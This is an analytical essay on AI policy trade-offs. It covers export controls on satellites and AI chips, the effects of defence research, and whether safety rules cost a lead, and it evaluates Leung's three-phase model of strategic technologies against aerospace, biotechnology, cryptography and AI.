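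State laws exclude most structural risks because, as FPF notes, they count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a "single incident". An arms race or the gradual loss of a million jobs would not qualify. The EU code of practice that guides developers concentrates on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, although the EU's term "systemic risk" sounds broader.

This is understandable. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, and officials can fine the company that made it, but nobody has that power over two countries racing each other.

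### Treaties and retraining

The international agreements that might restrain an AI arms race are weak so far. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side can inspect the other's command system, and both may have intended to keep people in charge anyway. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding one, does not cover national defence. International meetings have meanwhile shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

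Governments could also slow the race at home. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models improve. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first American bill to attempt this directly. The limits would apply to developers in the United States but not to their competitors in China.

Even a good agreement would be hard to evaluate. Suppose a treaty cut the yearly chance of a war started by AI from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of 20 years without such a war would rise from about 82% to 90%. Because that outcome would be likely with or without the treaty, it would be almost no evidence that the treaty had worked. Changes in aviation safety are easier to measure because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a regulator can notice within a few years if the risk of a crash has halved.

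Labour policy offers more cases to study, since millions of people change jobs every year, but it is often unclear why someone lost a job. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and in the first year almost none did. Employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs, or may not have wanted the publicity.

Governments usually respond to lost jobs with retraining. The United States has its longest experience with a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, and the evidence on whether it worked is mixed. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications were assigned, more or less by chance, to lenient or strict officials. He found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years,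 though their advantage had faded by the end. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers.

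## When do the three goals support each other, and when do they conflict?

Defence spending can help a country's economy as well as its armed forces. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American manufacturers sold, at about $50 each. The manufacturers learned from those orders, and by 1968 the average price was just over $2 and most sales went to other customers. But one success doesn't show how military research usually affects civilian industry, and economists who have tried to measure the effect disagree.

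### Does defence research raise productivity?

Governments choose which industries receive research money, and if they favour those already doing well, the money will seem to help even if it achieves nothing. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, avoided this problem by using changes in defence budgets. When a security scare pushes up a country's defence research, aerospace receives a lot more money and food processing hardly any extra, for reasons that have little to do with either industry's prospects. They used this method to study industries across the OECD countries and individual French firms.

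One study found that when a government increased its research funding for an industry by 10%, companies in that industry spent 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. Economists call this "crowding in". They had worried that public funding might reduce private research by replacing companies' own spending or bidding up the pay of scarce scientists. The extra private research also raised productivity. Some of the benefit went abroad, since companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too.

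However, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found little evidence that defence research brings lasting productivity gains. They classified every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, and followed national productivity for up to 15 years after each one. When Congress gave non-defence agencies enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1%, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. More defence research money goes on developing products than on basic science, and the armed forces classify much of the work. The gains may also take longer than 15 years to appear, and the estimates for defence are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

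Both studies could be right. Moretti and her co-authors compare industries, so they can detect an effect on aircraft makers that is too small to see in national productivity.

### What the Moon programme did for industry

The American space programme paid companies on an unusually large scale to do research for a national mission. In the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 0.7% of US GDP. But NASA hired companies that were already good at what it needed, and they might have grown without its contracts.

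Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports to find out which technologies the Soviet space programme was using, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. This showed which industries in which counties had been good at space technology before the space race. They compared these with other industries and places from 1947 to 1992.

The favoured industries grew by 35 to 50% relative to the others, Kantor explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). He and Whalley detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. Each dollar that NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 30-cent figure deserves some caution because Kantor and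 Whalley's 2023 draft put it at $1.60, though they found no technological spillovers in either version.

Kantor's explanation is that NASA combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but produced little new knowledge. In 1965, only 1.7% of the people working on its programmes were at universities.

The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it misses whatever satellites did for broadcasting and weather forecasting, which may matter a lot. Fieldhouse and Mertens did find productivity gains for the country as a whole, and NASA received most of the extra non-defence money in their study. Either the benefits of space research reached companies far from NASA's contractors, or other agencies produced most of the gains. Whalley advises judging such a programme by the value of its mission, which seems sensible while this remains unsettled.

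### When secrecy stops the spillovers

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They included work on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on a single day in November 1945. Secrecy could therefore have lasted five years for an inventor who applied in 1940, but only a few months for one who applied in 1945.

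*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the longer these inventions had stayed secret, the less likely later patents were to cite them. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarises an earlier draft, secret patents from 1945 received 15% more citations than those from 1940. Gross thinks a generation of follow-on inventions is missing. Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. National Cash Register faced losing its British patent rights unless it pursued an application that American law forbade it to disclose.

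On the other hand, the secrecy worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended.

Secrecy does the most economic damage when other inventors could have built on an idea and had no other way to learn of it. A government can hide a radar's range without holding back industry much, if it lets scientists publish the physics. Secrecy also achieves little when outsiders are making the same discoveries, as American officials found with cryptography. The Patent Office now issues few secrecy orders. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

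### A rule for export controls

An export control is a law that forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. It is the clearest case of conflict between the goals, because a country gives up profits from abroad in order to keep a technology from a rival. The control is worth having if

harm prevented > profit lost + wider value of the research lost

The harm prevented depends on how much of the supply the buyer can replace from elsewhere:

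harm prevented = harm from unrestricted sales × (1 − share of supply replaced)

Suppose unrestricted sales would do $10 billion of harm and earn $4 billion in profit. If foreign companies can replace 70% of the supply, a control that blocks these sales prevents only $3 billion of harm and gives up $4 billion in profit, so its losses exceed its benefits. If they can replace only 50%, the control prevents $5 billion of harm and its benefits exceed its losses. The break-even point is 60%.

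If the exporter cancels research because it has less money, and that research would have been worth $1.5 billion to other domestic companies, the control costs $5.5 billion and fails even at 50%. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* warns that export restrictions often stop a country's own innovators from "running faster".

Foreign supply also tends to grow, partly because the control gives foreign companies new customers. Suppose the $10 billion of harm and $4 billion of profit are spread evenly over five years, and foreigners replace 20% of the supply in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on up to 100%. In the first year, the control prevents $1.6 billion of harm and costs $0.8 billion in lost profit. The two are equal in the third year, and after that the lost profit is larger. Over the five years, the control prevents $4 billion of harm and costs $4 billion, so the government would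 have done better to lift it early.

Nobody can estimate the harm to within a billion dollars, so officials who fear a catastrophe can justify almost any control by assuming a large enough number. But if foreign suppliers can replace the entire supply, the control fails however large the harm is. The United States accepted this, at least on paper, in its 2006 space policy, under which officials were to look favourably on exports of anything already available on the world market.

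### Satellites after 1999

In 1995 and 1996 two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. Engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate because insurers wanted to know the causes. A congressional committee concluded that the engineers had given China information useful for missiles. Congress therefore put commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). American companies then needed permission at almost every stage of a sale, even to a friendly country.

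The State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). But companies said they had lost $2.35 billion of foreign sales over those years, mainly because licences took so long. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that the satellite operators Arabsat and Telesat Canada both turned to the European manufacturer Astrium, and that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American rules. The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts that would need a licence.

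The American share of the market fell, though by how much depends on the measure. These are the Air Force Research Laboratory's figures:

| American share of | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| The same, in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |

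The last row is probably the fairest test, because the market for big satellites in high geosynchronous orbit was steadier. In the late 1990s American companies built large fleets of small satellites for low orbits, which inflated their share of launches.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, thinks the controls are blamed too much for the decline. The telecoms bust of the early 2000s bankrupted several American satellite companies. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the sale, so some of the early decline came from orders placed before 1999. Alcatel's design also contained American parts that needed a licence. In 2011, a former commerce official said in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* that the lost share was permanently lost, but in 2013, with the controls still in force, the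 American share of manufacturing revenue reached 69%, higher than before the change.

Hoffner is persuasive about the timing, but his 69% is weaker evidence than it looks because the revenue figures include government satellites. The American government buys from American companies, so a few expensive military launches could raise the share even if no foreign customers returned.

Estimates of the total loss vary just as much. The Space Review put it at $2.5 to $6 billion between 1999 and the start of 2006. The industry's trade association claimed $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to Breaking Defense. These figures are all sales, but applying the rule requires profits. If satellite makers earned 10% on the $2.35 billion of sales they reported losing, they lost $235 million of profit in four years. They also spent about $49 million a year on complying with export controls. Over the four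 years, the lost profit and compliance spending add up to roughly $430 million, not counting any lost research.

A control that really held back Chinese missiles could easily be worth $430 million, but the controls on sales to allies were almost certainly not worth their cost. The companies had leaked advice about rockets, which their satellite licences had never allowed them to give. Slowing the sale of a satellite to Canada did nothing to prevent another such leak, and Canada could buy from Astrium anyway. The case for the controls on China is better, though China responded by developing its own satellite, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

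Congress took a long time to separate the two. By December 2000 some of the law's strongest supporters already thought they might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The Departments of Defense and State examined the danger of relaxing the rules in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (April 2012) and urged Congress to take most communications satellites off the munitions list (Pellerin, *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*, 2012). The change took effect in November 2014 and kept the ban on sales to China.

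### AI chips and the price of a licence

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just inside the limits. When the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well.

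Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell. China had provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year, about 13% of the total. By October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

Even so, Nvidia's total sales rose from $130 billion to more than $200 billion the following year. Unlike satellite makers, Nvidia had other buyers waiting. Demand for advanced chips far exceeds supply, as IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* points out, so the company could use scarce factory capacity to make chips for them. It lost only the difference between selling in China and selling elsewhere, which is much less than $17 billion. There is little sign that the controls left it short of money for research.

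In July 2025 Huang persuaded Donald Trump to allow H20 sales again, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it did without them. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 on the measure the controls use.

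The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids fees for licences. In January 2026 the administration got around this by putting a 25% import tariff on chips like the H200, which would pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. A new Commerce Department rule also limited how many of these chips a company could send to China, relative to its American sales.

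Taking a share of the revenue does not make a dangerous sale safer. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips to China at a profit of $6 billion. If the US government takes 25% of the revenue, it gets $2.5 billion and Nvidia keeps $3.5 billion, so the total gain is still $6 billion. If the chips do $8 billion of harm to the United States, the country is $2 billion worse off with or without the government's share.

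A charge could improve the decision if it matched the harm. If the charge were $8 billion, Nvidia would lose money on the deal and turn it down, so no ban would be needed. But the harm from a chip has no obvious connection to 15% or 25% of its price. A government that depends on the money may also find it harder to refuse the next licence.

### Have the chip controls worked?

The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building good models. Phenomenal World presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the controls: either DeepSeek built its R1 model without restricted American chips, in which case AI progress doesn't depend on those chips, or it used smuggled ones, as a US House committee concluded, in which case the controls don't work. By the rule above, however, a control that doesn't stop Chinese AI completely can still be worthwhile if it prevents part of the harm, for instance by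 making Chinese companies train fewer models or serve fewer customers.

IAPS argues that a company that learns to do more with each chip gains even more from having a lot of them. It is replying to some people's argument that scarcity helps Chinese companies by forcing them to use chips efficiently. AI companies everywhere are spending enormous sums to get more chips, which is hard to explain if having fewer were an advantage.

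China seems to have much less computing power. IAPS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared two of the largest sites and found that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. Two sites can't show the gap between the two countries, and part of that gap comes from how much American companies spend. Still, a gap this large suggests that China has not yet replaced most of what the controls withhold.

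Smuggling fills some of the gap. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, it is hard to judge whether enforcement is improving. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips, including H200s.

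Chinese chips are meeting more of China's demand. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. US export controls probably hastened this by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But Beijing had launched its plan for greater self-sufficiency, "Made in China 2025", seven years before the controls began, so Nvidia would probably have lost some of that business anyway. Relaxing the controls didn't reverse the trend. After Washington allowed H20 sales, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. Beijing reportedly blocked the H200 at first too, then approved some purchases.

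Governments also have to weigh the risk of retaliation against the harm their security measures prevent. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. It suspended the controls for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping.

On balance, the chip controls are easier to justify than the satellite controls were, because foreign companies could replace less of the supply and the exporter had other buyers. The justification gets weaker as Huawei's output grows. It also depends on how much harm Chinese AI would do with more chips, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

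### China's draft controls

China now has AI technology that it wants to keep from others. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore earn money from foreign users while keeping the model in China.

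The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Export controls can't withhold such technology, just as they can't withhold what buyers can get from foreign suppliers. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

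Beijing faces much the same trade-off as Washington. Chinese companies have won users around the world by releasing their models openly, and they would lose that advantage under a strict rule. The draft therefore offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

### Ministries against ministries

These disputes can also occur within a single government. Commerce ministry officials hear from exporters who are losing sales. Security officials would be blamed if a rival's missiles improved, but not if an exporter lost a contract to a French competitor.

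For most of the 1990s, the American departments of Commerce and State fought over control of satellite exports. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* describes how State handed Commerce control of some communications satellites in 1992 but kept those with militarily sensitive features. In 1995, a working group set up by State recommended a shorter list of sensitive features but opposed transferring the remaining satellites to Commerce. Commerce appealed to President Bill Clinton, who ruled in its favour in March 1996. To reassure the losing side, he had Commerce send each licence application to State, Defense, Energy and the arms control agency, and the five bodies decided the licence conditions by majority vote.

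Companies could face conflicting judgments about which department's permission they needed. The Commerce Department decided that its licence covered the report on one of the failed Chinese rockets, but congressional investigators concluded that the companies had needed permission from the State Department. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had bought the satellite business of Hughes, agreed to pay $32 million.

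Departments sometimes take an unexpected side. The Pentagon wants to deny technology to rivals, but it also needs healthy suppliers, so it ordered the 2007 study that documented the satellite makers' complaints. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which usually sides with exporters, used export controls to block Anthropic's new models.

The argument over chips divided the Trump administration along similar lines. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to sell chips to China. Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that allowing H20 sales was "a strategic misstep". Both camps said they wanted America to win the race with China, but they disagreed about whether Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia makes America stronger or weaker.

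### Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would let China take the lead. The best historical evidence for this kind of claim comes from medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law in a 1973 study, though critics pointed out that the decline had begun before the law passed. For years, British patients got many new drugs sooner than Americans.

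Yet American drug companies went on to lead the world. One likely reason is that the law applied to anyone who wanted to sell in the United States, including their Swiss and German competitors. A rule for selling in a large market burdens foreign and domestic companies alike, so it can slow an industry without changing who is ahead.

A country can also lose its lead through too little oversight. The poorly checked 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, and the company fell behind Airbus. Boeing had other troubles, but stricter certification of the MAX would probably not have left it worse off.

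How much a rule reduces a country's lead in AI depends largely on whether it delays the release of models or their development. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and every new American model has to wait 30 days for government testing. Each model would come out a month later, so customers would see a lead of five months instead of six. The lead would stay at five months with later models, because engineers can work on the next one during the wait. It would shrink further if the companies needed the lost month's revenue or user feedback to make progress.

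Unpredictable rules may do more damage than short delays. The satellite makers lost customers because licensing was slow, even though the State Department nearly always approved the licences. When Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for 18 days, foreign businesses learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Some of them may now prefer a model that Washington can't switch off, much as some satellite operators wanted "ITAR-free" satellites.

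A limit on the pace of development, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, could shrink the American lead far more than a testing period would. If American developers moved at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, a six-month lead would be gone in a year. In that case the opponents of regulation would be right, unless China accepted a similar limit or lacked the chips to keep up its own pace.

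Chip controls could therefore reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety rules. A developer with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead, whereas one with a close rival is tempted to neglect safety, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the United States would have to give up some of its lead for safety, and the Trump administration called its AI strategy "Winning the Race". The controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the US government cares more about staying ahead than about safety, which would make it harder to agree on limits that bind both countries.

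## Did earlier technologies follow the pattern, and has AI?

In the 1960s the US government had little reason to quarrel with the companies that made its satellites, because it paid for most of the work. They began to quarrel over exports once the companies had foreign customers. Leung thinks the timing of such conflicts is fairly regular. In her model, strategic general-purpose technologies pass through three phases, and what a government can do about them changes with each phase. She checked the model against the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, then used it in 2019 to make three forecasts about AI.

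### Three phases

During "emergence and promise", researchers make a series of discoveries that open up a new field. Nobody knows yet what will sell, so private investors mostly stay away. The government pays for much of the research because it can tolerate more risk.

"Commercialisation and proliferation" starts when the technology's commercial value becomes obvious. Scientists file patents and found companies, costs fall, and the market becomes global. The armed forces try to adopt it, other countries begin to catch up, and people start to worry about misuse.

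In the "consolidation and contestation" phase, a few companies come to dominate the market while their conflicts with the government get worse. A sudden event, such as an accident or an attack, often starts this phase by frightening the public and giving legislators a reason to act.

Leung dated the phases as follows:

| | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
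|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not reached by 2019 |

The opening phase lasted 10 years for cryptography and 56 for AI, so the model can at best predict what comes next, not when.

Leung assumes that the government wants the same three things throughout and that only its means of getting them change. The government's research money matters less as companies spend more, and its own laboratories fall behind. Its power to make laws becomes more useful because there are now products and companies to regulate. Public concern also limits the government more.

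Assuming that a government's goals are fixed makes the model much easier to use. A forecaster then only has to work out how the government's means will change, without also needing a theory of when and why its goals change.

### Aerospace: military power first

Leung begins her aerospace case in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American government wanted space technology for military strength and protection from the Soviets. The armed forces used satellite communication and navigation before many civilian customers did.

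The commercial market caught up with the military market slowly. Around 2000, companies launched roughly as many spacecraft for commercial customers as for military ones, and by 2010 they launched 50% more. But the industry still depended on the government as a customer. Even SpaceX, which presented itself as a new kind of space company, got its first outside investment from DARPA in 2004 and relied on a NASA contract for stability. Aerospace companies therefore rarely resisted the government, apart from the dispute over satellite exports.

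### Biotechnology: growth first, then fear of attack

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice genes from one organism into another. Other scientists soon worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe by mistake, and in 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary pause in some experiments. The next year, researchers met at Asilomar in California, with an agenda that did not include deliberate misuse. They agreed on precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them.

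The scientists also hoped to convince Congress that it didn't need to pass a law. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for the gene-splicing research it paid for. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on everyone doing such research in the city. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills in 1978, but none passed, partly because researchers lobbied against them. Some researchers withdrew their earlier warnings, saying they had exaggerated the danger.

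By then the government could foresee a biotechnology industry. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a genetically modified bacterium, and Congress let universities patent discoveries they had made with federal money. The number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993.

The balance changed in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's own biodefence laboratory. Congress restricted who could handle dangerous pathogens and made laboratories register them. Federal spending on biodefence rose from $685 million in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2009.

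Officials also began to treat foreign scientists as a risk. In the first half of 2003, visa refusals disrupted at least 24 biodefence projects at 20 universities. Foreign applications to American graduate programmes in the life sciences fell by 24% the following year, at least partly because of the new restrictions.

The government had less success controlling what scientists published. In 2011 two teams reported changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. A government advisory board opposed publishing the papers in full, but after scientists protested, it backed revised versions in March 2012. That year the government introduced a review of risky experiments on fifteen pathogens and toxins, but only at institutions that took federal money. In 2017 the company Tonix announced that it had paid scientists to synthesise horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The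 review didn't apply, because the money was private and horsepox wasn't on the list.

The horsepox case supports Leung's point that the government's means of control change. From 1976 on, officials attached many of their safety rules to research grants, which is simpler than passing a law. But this works less well as private funding becomes dominant. The companies that spend the most on AI research today don't need grants, so a government that wants to control their experiments needs legislation.

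Leung is less convincing when she describes protection from risk as a goal that gained importance later. Concern about accidents was high in the 1970s and faded in the 1980s. Concern returned after 2001, this time about terrorism. Leung treats all risks as one goal, which hides both the earlier peak and the change in what people feared.

The military goal also did not rise steadily. The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until Richard Nixon ended it in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. Leung's evidence that military interest grew again is mostly recent, such as DARPA's 2014 programme to apply engineering methods to biology. Much of the Pentagon's work in this field is meant to protect troops and civilians from disease or attack, so it could equally count as reducing risk.

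### Cryptography: security first, then sales

Until the 1970s, most American expertise in secret codes belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA feared that foreigners would adopt codes it couldn't break. It pressed researchers to withdraw papers, sought conditions on government grants, and used secrecy orders to block patents. Many researchers agreed to let the agency see their papers before publication. By the 1980s, though, the NSA had largely given up on controlling research and was trying to control products instead.

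Encryption software was legally a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could get one quickly only for weak encryption, with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion, few enough for computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 machines.

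The government's standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, which allow 65,536 times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. At Goldberg's speed, finding the right key would have taken about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Software companies would struggle to sell foreign banks a product that a well-organised criminal might break.

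In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to satisfy the police and industry with the Clipper chip. The chip would strongly encrypt phone calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. Foreigners had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and few Americans wanted one either.

Strong encryption was spreading despite US export rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, persuaded a federal court that computer code is a form of speech. By 1999 researchers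 at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

Leung concludes that the economic goal became more important, but the change in policy doesn't show this by itself. There was certainly more to gain economically, since online shopping needed strong encryption and American companies wanted to sell it. By then, though, foreigners could also get strong encryption elsewhere, so even a government that cared as much about security as ever would have had reason to give up the controls.

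### Were the goals constant?

Leung recorded whether each goal became more important over time:

| | Economic growth | Military leadership | Risk mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Biotechnology | Constant | Rose | Rose |
| Cryptography | Rose | Constant | Constant |
| AI, to 2019 | Constant | Rose | Rose |

All three goals stayed constant only in aerospace. Even that is doubtful, because Leung writes elsewhere in the thesis that the economic goal "emerged later". If her table reflected that, none of the four technologies would fit the assumption.

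The assumption could still be right if "constant" refers to what a government wants, not to which goals it currently acts on most. Suppose officials will spend up to the expected damage from an attack that would cost $100 billion. If they think the chance of one is 0.1% a year, they will spend up to $100 million a year. If a smaller attack convinces them that the chance is 5%, they will spend up to $5 billion a year. Spending could then rise fifty-fold even though they want safety no more than before.

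Leung could have made this defence, since she builds her model on an approach in international relations that separates what actors want from what they believe. But the defence makes the assumption hard to test. Historians can usually see what a government did but have to infer what it wanted and believed, so almost any change of policy could be attributed to a change of belief.

The Trump administration's treatment of AI risk is a harder case for this defence. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Later that year his officials removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. By June 2026 the administration was asking to test powerful models early and had blocked two of them. The retreat from safety followed an election, not new evidence that AI was safe. The new officials may always have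 believed the danger was small, or they may have had different goals.

### Leung's repair

To explain the cases that don't fit the pattern, Leung distinguishes between defence-first technologies, which begin mainly as military projects, and civilian-first ones, which researchers or firms begin for other reasons. With defence-first technologies, governments start by pursuing military strength and protection from security risks, and economic gain becomes important later. With civilian-first technologies, economic gain comes first. She classes aerospace and cryptography as defence-first, and biotechnology and AI as civilian-first.

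This idea is sensible because a defence ministry that starts a programme already has a military purpose in mind, and has little reason to consider export earnings until there is something to export. But it is hard to decide which technologies belong in which group.

Leung calls AI civilian-first because it began as an intellectual project at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, but she writes that the field was "very much born out of" early government investment, mainly through DARPA. She calls cryptography defence-first because the NSA developed it in secret, although she acknowledges that academics founded the modern field independently. AI looks more like a defence-first technology if classified by its funding, and cryptography looks civilian-first if classified by who published its founding ideas.

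The label also depends on the starting date. Aerospace is clearly defence-first if its history begins with Sputnik, but less clearly so if it begins in 1903, when the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, flew the first successful powered aeroplane. A technology with several origins can fit either label, so someone who already knows the outcome could choose the one that supports the theory.

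Leung suggests two other explanations for the model's misses. A government has more power over an industry that depends on it as a customer, which explains why aerospace companies were so compliant. Companies also differ in how much they fear public criticism. Apple and Google publicly resisted government demands for access to encrypted data, while less visible telecoms and infrastructure companies cooperated. The difference was smaller than it appeared in public, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that big consumer companies were also handing over data under legal orders.

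### How much can three cases show?

The model's overall record looks quite good. Leung compared the history of each earlier technology with 24 predictions about what the government, firms and researchers would want, what would help or limit them, and how they would get along. Of the 72 predictions, 53 matched, or about 74%. Three failed for cryptography, six for biotechnology and ten for aerospace. Aerospace, the only technology whose goals stayed constant in her table, therefore fits the rest of the model worst.

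The most reliable prediction was that companies would replace the government as the main source of research funding, which happened in all three cases. The predictions about public concern were much less reliable. Leung herself found the evidence inconclusive on whether public concern gave researchers influence or restrained anyone else.

But 74% overstates how well the model has done. Six of the matches come from predicting that firms would keep seeking profit and researchers would keep doing research, which is nearly true by definition. Leung also judged the matches herself, on the same three histories she had used to refine the model.

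Leung's choice of cases also favours the model. She said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that her research began with the question of how people had handled earlier competition over technologies like AI. She then selected technologies of high economic value and high relevance to security, so it is no surprise that the government wanted money and security from them. The order in which it pursued these goals and the way its power changed are more informative, but three American cases are very few from which to establish either.

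It would count against the theory if a government had pursued a civilian-first technology for military strength long before it cared about the economic gains, or had permanently given up one of the goals while the technology still offered it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons comes close to the second case, but he gave up only one military use, and the Pentagon still wanted protection against such weapons. A mature technology whose research still depended mostly on public money would count against the account of changing means.

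For a fair test, someone would have to classify a technology before knowing how its politics turned out. Quantum computing is a candidate. University physicists developed the basic ideas, but intelligence agencies became interested in the 1990s, after the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break widely used codes. Quantum computing doesn't clearly fit any one group under Leung's rule, so she would first need to make the rule more precise.

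### Scoring the forecasts for AI

Leung made her 2019 forecasts conservative by extending past trends. She was arguing against the popular view that AI companies were too big to regulate. She expected the government to become more willing and more able to control AI. An order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide suggests that she was right about this.

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
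|---|---|---|
| The government will use export controls on AI | It restricted chips from 2022 and blocked two models in 2026 | Right |
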